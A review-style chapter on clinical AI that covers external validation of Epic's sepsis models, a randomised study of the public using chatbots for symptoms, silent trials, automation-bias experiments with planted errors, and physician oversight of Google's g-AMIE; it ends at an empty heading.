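Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their record. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The first version used the same fixed weights at every hospital, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

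In 2021, Wong et al. published an external validation of a sepsis prediction model, meaning a test on patients from outside the model's development. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model did worse than earlier reports had suggested, with an AUC of 0.63. Its sensitivity was 33%, so it missed two of every three patients with sepsis, and its positive predictive value was 12%, so about seven of every eight alerts were false. Results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from external validations of this version ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

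Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons for the poor results of Epic's sepsis model. The model used antibiotics as a warning sign, but clinicians often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the score could rise after a clinician had reached the same conclusion. Epic also developed the model using a definition of sepsis that was not based on clinical criteria, and the model may have generalised poorly to new hospitals.

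Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Unlike the first, it uses an ensemble of decision trees. It is trained to predict sepsis using an international expert definition based on signs of infection and organ failure. Each hospital adjusts the model to its own past patients before switching it on. Epic's own tests at three sites gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86.

Wong and colleagues then checked the new version in live use on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. To compare the sites, they set each site's cut-off so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases there.

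| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Cut-off score | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

These AUCs are about as good as Epic's or better, so test performance carried over in this case. The new version also beat the old one at all four sites, where the old one had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14%. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from adjusting the model to each hospital, because Epic changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis at the same time.

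The table also shows that alert cut-offs did not carry over between hospitals. A score of 30 would have triggered an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. A hospital that used another's cut-off could easily miss many cases or get far more alerts than it expected. MetroHealth had the best AUC and specificity, but its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

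False alarms are even more common for short-term predictions. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and sepsis within the next four hours is much rarer than sepsis at some point during a hospital stay. Wong and colleagues found that only 2% to 4% of high scores were followed by sepsis within four hours. Staff would have to assess between 24 and 69 high scores to find one such case.

To check whether the new model only confirmed what clinicians already suspected, Wong and colleagues repeated the analysis using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Their figures leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using such early scores. This removed between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases, depending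 on the site, so the model would catch a smaller share of all sepsis cases in a hospital than of the cases studied.

Performance also held up in two thyroid studies. Li and Wang describe a program that distinguishes one type of thyroid cancer from a benign tumour on ultrasound. Its AUC was 0.816, 0.847 and 0.837 in three groups of patients not used to develop it. A second program, which measures proteins, had an AUC of 0.94 on tissue samples from outside its development group and 0.93 on needle samples that researchers collected as patients came in at nine centres. But both studies relied on patients who went on to have surgery, so they provide little evidence about the less suspicious nodules that most clinics see.

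### When people put the questions

Language models tested on written cases usually receive a complete description of the patient, but members of the public who ask a chatbot about their symptoms have to decide what to mention.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help people identify possible conditions and choose the right level of care. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each participant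 imagined being the patient, chose a level of care and named the relevant conditions. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. The models chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases by themselves. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

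In the transcripts, the models named a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, so some information was lost before users had to choose an answer. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that the user's first message left out important information in 16, though in seven of those the user supplied more later. The models also made mistakes. Two users described symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words; one was correctly advised to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

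The rest of the loss came after the model had named the right condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

Two kinds of test without human participants did not predict these results. The first used 236 medical licensing exam questions on the same conditions. The models mostly reached the pass mark, and in several cases they scored above 80% on the questions while people using them scored below 20% on the matching scenario. In the second, a language model played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people, and their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real participants.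 They also behaved too consistently. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients or none chose the right level of care.

The participants were not ill and had no medical training, and they used models from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether people using them would do better. Clinicians know which symptoms matter and would probably leave out less, so the study doesn't show how much of a model's test performance would be lost when a clinician uses it. Its findings are still a reason to be careful with results such as those of OpenAI's o1, which read records that clinicians had already written up. A doctor who types two lines into an assistant between appointments gives it much less information. AMIE may avoid some of this loss because it asks the questions, though it was tested with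 actors, who may describe symptoms from a script more fully than patients do.

### What a silent trial can and cannot find

A hospital can find some of these problems with a silent trial, before any treating clinician sees an output. Researchers save the outputs and compare them with the patients' diagnoses once these are known. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that live data capture the hospital's real mix of patients, its workflow and the variation in how staff acquire images, all of which stored data may miss.

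The silent trial first shows whether the system receives usable input. A scan may be in a format the system cannot read, or a blood result may arrive hours later than it did in the stored records. The trial also shows how common the disease is locally and how well the system is calibrated there. If the reported risks are too high or too low, the hospital can recalibrate the system or move the cut-off before launch.

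When a disease is rare, a silent trial takes longer to give a precise estimate of sensitivity than of the false-alarm rate. In the clinic where 2% of patients have the disease, a trial of 1,000 patients would include 980 without it. If the system raised false alarms for 98 of them, the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate would be about 8% to 12%. Only 20 patients would have the disease, and if the system caught 18 of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would be about 70% to 97%. The trial could reveal an unmanageable number of alerts but could not rule out that the system misses a quarter of cases.

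A silent trial in a thyroid clinic could also miss errors, because the clinic does not biopsy every nodule. If the clinician and the program both judged a cancer to be benign, nobody would biopsy it, and the trial might count the error as a correct answer. Following up patients who had no biopsy would reduce this problem, but slowly.

Hospitals in the UK's National Health Service have used this approach for a system that looks for abnormalities on chest X-rays. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how the system first ran in "shadow mode" and how the findings helped staff choose its settings and prepare the safety documents for live use.

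Hiding a model's output from clinicians also prevents it from affecting the outcomes used to evaluate the model. When Wong and colleagues studied the second version of the Epic model, clinicians could already see its alerts. An alert might lead to early treatment that prevented organ failure, and would then count as false. It might also prompt the cultures and antibiotics that form part of the definition of sepsis, which would make the model look better. The rate of sepsis stayed close to its earlier level at all four sites, which is some reassurance that these effects were small. The old version ran silently during the study, so its alerts could no longer influence care.

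Silent trials vary widely in quality. Lana Tikhomirov, who co-wrote the review that found 75 of them, says that some used measures with no clinical value and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting (Adelaide University, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, 2026). *AI as an intervention* recommends measuring something closely related to the patient outcome that the system is meant to improve. Project CANAIRI, a collaboration presented in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025), is developing guidance. McCradden would like silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt an AI tool.

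*Transforming sepsis management* notes that running a model silently, with its alerts hidden from clinicians, complicates informed consent. If a silent sepsis model flagged a patient whom the staff believed to be well, the researchers would have a possible warning that nobody treating the patient could see. Hiding the alerts is easiest to justify while there are good reasons to doubt them, and becomes harder to justify as evidence grows that they are right. A silent trial therefore needs a planned end. Its result applies to the period in which it ran, since performance can still change after launch.

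Clinicians don't see the system's output during a silent trial, so the trial cannot show how they would respond to it. A silent trial of S-Detect could have revealed that its answers changed with the image, but not that its label would lead some operators to abandon correct biopsy recommendations. The chest X-ray study used shadow mode partly because this removed any risk of automation bias, so it could not measure that risk.

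Conversational assistants are even harder to test silently. A hospital can run a sepsis model on every patient's record without showing clinicians the results, but a clinician's second question to a language model depends on seeing its first answer. Researchers can still test such a model on questions or notes from real patients, as Kotan and Evren did with ultrasound images, but they then choose the inputs themselves. To find out what clinicians ask, leave out and believe, they have to let clinicians use the model.

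## Can clinicians catch the system's errors?

Clinicians who review a system's answers can correct wrong ones, but they can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Their review reduces the number of errors only if they correct more errors than they introduce.

### What a check has to achieve

Suppose a system errs in a share e of cases. The clinician corrects a share c of those errors and wrongly overrides a share f of the correct outputs. The errors that remain are the system's errors that the clinician missed, plus the correct outputs that the clinician replaced with something wrong:

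final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

If e = 5%, c = 60% and f = 3%, the system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, of which the clinician corrects 30 and misses 20. The clinician also wrongly overrides, on average, 28.5 of the system's 950 correct answers. The total is 48.5 errors, compared with 50 for the system alone, even though the clinician catches most errors and rarely rejects a correct answer.

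The check breaks even when the final error rate equals e:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f = e

(1 − e)f = ec

f = ec / (1 − e) = 0.03 / 0.95 ≈ 3.2%

If a clinician wrongly overrides more than about 3.2% of correct outputs, the clinician and system together will make more errors than the system alone. The table shows how this limit changes with the system's error rate if the clinician still corrects 60% of errors.

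| System's error rate (e) | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Correct outputs per 1,000 cases | Break-even f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 800 | 15% |
| 10% | 60 | 900 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 30 | 950 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 6 | 990 | 0.6% |

As systems improve, it becomes harder for a clinician's check to do more good than harm. The clinician is like a test with sensitivity c and false-alarm rate f for a disease that is becoming rarer, so a growing share of the alarms are false. In the example with a 5% error rate, the clinician is right in 30 of 58.5 overrides, or about half.

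The formula treats each answer as either right or wrong, and it counts an error as corrected only if the clinician ends with the right answer. Replacing one wrong diagnosis with another doesn't count. The formula uses the system's error rate in that clinic, which may be higher than in the test. It also treats c and f as independent, but they probably rise together, because a more suspicious clinician will catch more errors and also reject more good answers.

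The formula also counts all errors equally, although a missed cancer matters more than an unnecessary scan. If each error that the clinician corrects would have done three times as much harm as each wrongful override, the break-even f in the example rises to about 9.5%. Clinician checks can therefore reduce harm to patients even when the number of errors stays the same.

Finally, the formula compares the clinician-system pair with the system alone. A clinic deciding whether to adopt a system will usually want to compare the pair with its clinicians working unaided. If they would make 150 errors in the same 1,000 cases, 48.5 is a large improvement.

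### Experiments with planted errors

To measure c, researchers have to know which outputs are wrong, so they usually plant the errors. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed 265 physicians in the US and Canada eight chest X-rays, each with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis. Two of the eight suggestions each physician saw were wrong. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

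Radiologists rated the advice lower when they believed it came from AI. But their diagnoses were about as accurate whether or not the advice was labeled as AI, so their stated doubts did not make them more accurate. Both radiologists and internal and emergency physicians made much less accurate diagnoses when the advice was wrong. Among the internal and emergency physicians, 42% gave a wrong diagnosis every time they received wrong advice, and 17% never did. For radiologists, both figures were 28%.

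Each physician saw only two wrong suggestions, so "every time" means twice, and these percentages don't reliably separate gullible readers from critical ones. The experiment also had no cases without advice for comparison, and some physicians would have missed the diagnosis anyway, especially in the two cases where the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of the lung, places that readers are known to overlook. More encouragingly, physicians who relied on wrong advice tended to be less confident in their diagnosis, so some may have sensed a problem without acting on it.

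In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The corresponding figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers.

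These last figures are estimates of c, and all are below the 60% in the example above. But the experiment may have encouraged trust in the system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the first 10 mammograms served to make the system credible and that no real system was involved. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people's early experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. A hospital that starts with a demonstration on easy cases might accidentally encourage trust in much the same way.

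Neither experiment compared wrong advice with no advice. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study on finding lung cancer in chest X-rays, made this comparison with the same radiologists in each condition. They made more errors with wrong AI results than without AI. They missed 2.7% of abnormalities without AI, and between 20.7% and 33.0% when the AI result wrongly indicated that there was none, depending on how the researchers presented the results. False positives rose from 51.4% without AI to between 80.5% and 86.0% when the AI result wrongly indicated an abnormality.

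*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial by Qazi and colleagues of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to question them and how to judge their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of them received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

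Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers for the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given unchanged recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given some flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Half of the second group's recommendations contained errors, so if the groups did equally well on the other three vignettes, the loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points.

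NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that the recommendations were optional and that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted them. Gaube and colleagues had suggested that giving advice only on request might reduce over-reliance. It may do so, but making the advice optional was clearly not enough to prevent over-reliance here. The trial cannot show how much worse the physicians did than they would have done without ChatGPT, because both groups had it, or how much the course helped, because everyone had taken it.

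In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 AI-trained physicians judged six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, a numerical accuracy rating for each recommendation, and a traffic light based on that rating. Each rating was the average from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9).

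The physicians in this trial had help finding the errors, so its result is better evidence about a second AI check than about clinicians' own vigilance. Other models also had a good chance of noticing the errors, because the researchers planted them in answers that the models might otherwise have got right. If ChatGPT made a mistake because the published literature is misleading, the three models that rated it might well make the same mistake, and the light could be green. A test on errors that models make by themselves would be more informative.

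Planted errors also differ from real ones because researchers choose them, and errors that are easy to write may be easier or harder to notice than those a real system makes. They are also far more common in these experiments than in a good system. In the study of chest X-rays, a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, as were 30% of those on the main set of mammograms and half of the recommendations for one group in the trial in Pakistan. Clinicians may become suspicious when every second case contains an error, but stop looking after 200 correct outputs in a row. The experiments are also too short to show much about fatigue.

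In pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives a lower estimate of about 7% for the frequency of automation bias "in its purest form". This counts only errors that clinicians would have been unlikely to make without the system, so it is narrower than the share of wrong suggestions that people follow. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but there were so few that the experiment could easily have missed an effect. Participants did align more closely with wrong outputs when they were short of time.

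### Explanations and citations

Regulators and developers have hoped that explanations would help clinicians recognise errors. If the system shows why it reached an answer, a clinician can reject the answer when the reasoning is bad.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was to be the cause. They judged two vignettes without AI, three with the output of a reasonably accurate model and three with the output of a biased one. Half also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the chest X-ray that shows which areas influenced the model.

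The researchers biased the models on purpose. One model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the heatmap then highlighted irrelevant features, such as older patients' low bone density. A clinician who understood the heatmap could have noticed that it highlighted bone, which has little to do with pneumonia.

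Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. The difference between these two losses was 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the heatmaps may have reduced the loss a little or not at all. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of participants did not know that models could be systematically biased, and the researchers suggested that more training or written explanations might work better than pictures.

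We can also use these figures to estimate roughly how often a model could be biased before it did more harm than good. A gain of 2.9 points on ordinary outputs offsets a loss of 11.3 points on biased ones if about one output in five is biased. This estimate is very uncertain, because the intervals around the two effects allow anything from about 3% to 42%. Still, the same tool can help clinicians on average and seriously mislead them about one group of patients, such as the oldest.

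Studies that tested explanations on correct and incorrect outputs together have also found little benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. When they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction, it was 88.5%, which was not a statistically significant gain over the prediction alone. Language models write explanations in fluent prose, which may be more persuasive than a heatmap. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark paper on second opinions from language models, cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which such explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, despite containing a fair number of errors.

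Citations are a different kind of support, because a clinician can check whether the source backs the answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a program called CORA that answers questions about skin disease by searching clinical guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and links each answer to its sources. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then again after seeing CORA's answer and its sources. They also judged whether each source supported the answer. CORA's wrong answers were its own mistakes, not errors planted for the study.

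The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of their 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. When physicians were wrong at first and CORA was right, they switched to CORA's answer 64.3% of the time. When they were right at first and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time. Physicians who followed every suggestion would have kept their answer close to 0% of the time in those cases, so these physicians were not simply deferring to the program.

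The citations strongly affected both behaviours. The table shows the share of decisions in which physicians acted correctly, depending on whether they thought at least one source supported CORA's answer.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: physician switched | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
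| CORA wrong, physician right at first: physician held on | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians nearly always rejected CORA's wrong answers when these seemed to have no supporting source. When a wrong answer seemed to have one, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Trusting the citations was generally sensible, because CORA was right on 92.9% of questions for which most raters found a supporting source and on 65.8% of the others. But it didn't help physicians catch wrong answers that seemed to have a source, which were the ones most likely to mislead them.

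The size of this effect is uncertain, partly because the comparison rests on only 48 decisions in which CORA was wrong and the physician had been right. The researchers also didn't randomise the citations, so physicians who were already persuaded by an answer may have been more willing to see support for it in the source. The researchers reminded physicians above every rating to judge the source and not the answer, but nobody can separate the two completely. An experiment that randomly attached good and bad sources to the same wrong answer would give a more reliable estimate.

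The formula from the beginning of this section can also be applied to the published counts. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, an error rate of 12.5%. Physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those 92, so c was about 34%. In 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, they ended with a wrong answer, mostly because they kept their own first choice, so f was about 10%. The next table compares these figures with those from the mammography experiment, where f is the share of correct suggestions after which readers still chose a wrong category.

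| Readers | System's error rate (e) | Errors corrected (c) | Correct outputs lost (f) | Break-even f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | 30% | 19.8% | 20.3% | 8.5% |
| Same study, moderately experienced | 30% | 24.8% | 18.7% | 10.6% |
| Same study, very experienced | 30% | 45.5% | 17.7% | 19.5% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 12.5% | 33.7% | 10.4% | 4.8% |

Only the very experienced radiologists did better than the suggestions they were checking, with an error rate of about 29% compared with 30%. The dermatology physicians made errors in 17.4% of decisions, far better than their 29.2% without help but worse than the 12.5% they would have had by accepting every answer. These results don't show that physicians should accept every answer, because the questions were multiple-choice and the mammography measure counts a neighbouring BI-RADS category as an error even where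 the patient's care would be the same. But a large part of the errors in both studies came from rejecting correct outputs. In the dermatology study, physicians ended with a wrong answer in 67 decisions where CORA was right and in 61 where it was wrong. In the mammography experiment, wrong suggestions accounted for more of the errors, but more than a third of the errors in each group of readers were on mammograms where the suggestion was correct.

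### How much do clinicians gain on average?

Averages combine the help from correct outputs with the harm from wrong ones. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) reported a randomised trial of GPT-4 with 50 physicians, 26 fully qualified and 24 in training. Each had an hour for up to six diagnostic vignettes. All could use their ordinary resources, and half could also use GPT-4. Brodeur and colleagues later tested o1-preview on the same six vignettes.

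Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with ordinary resources (95% interval 2 to 30), according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The trial doesn't show why physicians gained so little from a tool that did better than they did. They may have asked it poor questions, as members of the public did in the study by Bean and colleagues, or read good answers and kept to their own opinion, as many physicians did with CORA.

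Results have improved since then. AI Consilium summarises a second trial by Goh and colleagues (2025) in which physicians made management decisions, such as what to do next once the diagnosis is clear. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without but took longer. It also describes a trial by Everett and colleagues (2026) in which AI support improved diagnostic performance over conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

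Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled studies of clinicians using language models and came to a similar view. In studies with three groups, clinicians with AI did not consistently do better than AI alone. The three studies that measured time showed no overall difference (clinicians took 0.4 minutes longer with AI, interval 4.2 minutes shorter to 5.0 minutes longer). AI improved the quality of clinical documents, but about 26% to 36% of these documents still contained factual errors. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

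*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review by Strong, Rogers and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*, is the broadest overview. They searched 17,463 records and included 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Most of the studies reported benefits for clinicians working with AI, particularly in interpreting diagnostic tests. Vasey's earlier review of 37 studies found no robust evidence of such a benefit. The two reviews are not directly comparable, because the 2026 paper is a scoping review, which maps the research, and its count of favourable studies doesn't measure how large or reliable the benefit is.

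Strong and colleagues also found that the studies defined effectiveness in different ways and mostly measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. Few tested questions of accountability or patient safety, though many discussed them. The favourable results in most studies are therefore weak evidence about whether clinicians catch dangerous errors. If AI corrects 30 of a clinician's mistakes and introduces five new ones, a study will report a benefit, even though the new ones may be more serious.

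Clinicians with AI can do better than clinicians alone but worse than AI alone, and this may be the usual pattern. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a meta-analysis by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that the combination rarely achieves what they call full complementarity, where people and AI together outperform either one alone. For error-catching, the comparison with AI alone is the more demanding one. A hospital that keeps a clinician in the process to catch the system's errors is relying on the combination being better than the system.

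A poor result in that comparison doesn't mean the clinician is dispensable. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies have tested fixed texts or structured tasks instead of live consultations, so they don't measure what clinicians would notice at the bedside.

### Judging before or after seeing the answer

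Hospitals can ask clinicians to commit to an answer before seeing the system's output, as Chanda and colleagues did with CORA and Edström and colleagues did with S-Detect, or show the output together with the case.

It seems safer for clinicians to commit to their own answer before seeing the system's. They have to think the case through, and a disagreement between the two answers is a clear signal to look again. Gaube and colleagues note that physicians usually ask a colleague for advice after their own first review, whereas a system that shows its answer at once may lead them to look mainly for findings that confirm it. This is the anchoring effect, in which the first answer a person sees sways their judgement.

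However, Liu and colleagues found that clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI output at the same time than when they judged the case first. Junior clinicians also gained more than senior ones. Deference may explain both findings. If the system is more accurate than the clinician, deferring to it more often will raise average accuracy, and juniors and people who have not yet committed to an answer probably defer more easily. But deferring does harm when the system is wrong. In the mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was more often than experienced radiologists did.

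The average therefore does not show which order is better for catching errors. Settling that would take a study that randomised the order and reported c and f separately. For a weak system, or for errors that could kill, judging first looks preferable even if it lowers average accuracy somewhat and takes more of the clinician's time. It also leaves a record of what the clinician thought before seeing the output, so a hospital can count how often the system changed a decision for better or worse.

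A third arrangement lets the AI system talk to the patient and has a physician review the result afterwards. Google built a version of AMIE for this purpose, called g-AMIE, and described it in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. It works in these steps:

1. g-AMIE interviews the patient by text chat. It may not give a diagnosis or treatment advice, and a separate program checks each reply and removes any advice that slips in.
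2. When it has enough information, g-AMIE writes a clinical note with the patient's account, the measurable findings, an assessment and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
3. A primary care physician reads the note next to the full transcript of the conversation and can edit any part of the note.
4. The physician either sends the message to the patient or asks for a follow-up consultation.

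The overseeing physicians in the study had at least five years' experience and had supervised other clinicians. They reviewed interviews with actors in 60 scenarios. The interviewer was g-AMIE, a less experienced primary care physician, or a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The final decisions were better after g-AMIE's interviews than after those by either group of clinicians. Reviewing g-AMIE's work also took less time than physicians had needed for a full consultation in earlier research.

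This does not yet show that the overseers caught g-AMIE's errors, because a better final decision may come from a better draft that needed little correction. The arrangement also makes some errors easier to catch than others. An overseer can compare the note with the transcript and find a symptom that the note left out or got wrong, but a question that g-AMIE never asked is much harder to notice. One of the notes in the study proposed next steps without mentioning that the patient might have to go to hospital for them. The International AI Safety Report 2026 makes this distinction for automated systems in general, between people acting on incorrect advice and people overlooking problems that the system failed to flag. Almost all the experiments with planted errors tested wrong advice. The chest X-ray pilot is an exception because some of its false results were failures to flag an abnormality.

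*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which patients talked to a chatbot, PreA, before real consultations with specialists. To check whether the physicians copied the chatbot's assessments, the researchers compared notes from consultations with and without PreA. A program trained to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than chance, and the notes did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans.

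The researchers regard this as compelling evidence against direct copying. It is good news about automation bias, but the notes would also look alike if physicians had made little use of the assessments, or if the assessments had mostly matched what physicians would have written without them. Similar notes do not show whether physicians noticed when the chatbot was wrong.

### When clinicians use only part of the advice

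Many treatment decisions do not fit the formula's assumption that a clinician either accepts an output or overrides it. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) observed 24 intensive care clinicians thinking aloud as they made decisions about real past cases of sepsis with the help of a system called the AI Clinician. The system sorts patients into 750 states by their vital signs and laboratory results. Every four hours it recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

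Some clinicians ignored the AI's recommendations in every decision, and others adopted some part of them each time. Others accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. But many followed one part of a recommendation and rejected, adjusted or postponed another, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. For instance, a clinician might give the recommended fluids but wait to see whether the patient still needed a vasopressor. Explanations made clinicians more confident in the AI and in their own decisions, but did not seem to change how often they agreed with it.

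Neither c nor f can be calculated for these decisions, because experts disagree about how to treat many patients with sepsis and nobody can know what would have happened to a particular patient under another treatment. The AI Clinician has drawn criticism because its recommendations often differ from what bedside clinicians think is best. When a clinician rejected its advice, the rejection may have prevented an error or denied the patient a better treatment. A clinician who followed only part of the advice may also have ended up with a combination of treatments that neither the clinician nor the system would have chosen alone.

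In a later position paper, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that research on medical AI depends too heavily on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the system's own task. They have four objections:

- Clinicians often rely on advice in part, which studies that count only acceptance or rejection cannot record.
- The experiment may give the system a role that it would not have in practice. A clinician may consider a suggestion carefully in a study, whereas in a hospital the same suggestion might appear after the clinician has already placed the order.
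- The system's task may be only a small part of the clinician's work. A wrong diagnosis could still prompt a test or an early follow-up appointment that helps the patient.
- Clinicians may find uses that nobody planned, such as showing an explanation to a patient or using it to justify a decision to colleagues.

They also think we should not expect results from one role to carry over to another. They believe that neglecting this point has caused confusion about when people and AI work well together, and cite *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a systematic review and meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. A system that sends alerts and one that acts as a colleague may need different measures of success.

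The first objection seems right for treatment decisions such as those in intensive care, but it has less force for diagnoses with a firm reference standard. A physician who gives up a correct diagnosis of skin disease because of a misleading citation has made an error. The objection that a wrong suggestion might lead to a useful test is a fair criticism of vignette experiments, which end when the participant gives an answer. But that benefit is hypothetical, and a test prompted this way could just as well delay the right treatment.

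Sivaraman and colleagues want to keep measures of reliance but recommend making experiments more like clinical work. For example, radiologists could write their diagnosis in free text, as they would for a real patient, instead of being asked whether they accept the system's suggestion. Researchers could still plant errors and count how many end up in the written report. The report would also show whether the radiologist expressed doubt or requested another scan, which a count of accepted and rejected outputs leaves out.

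## Do patients benefit when clinicians use these systems?

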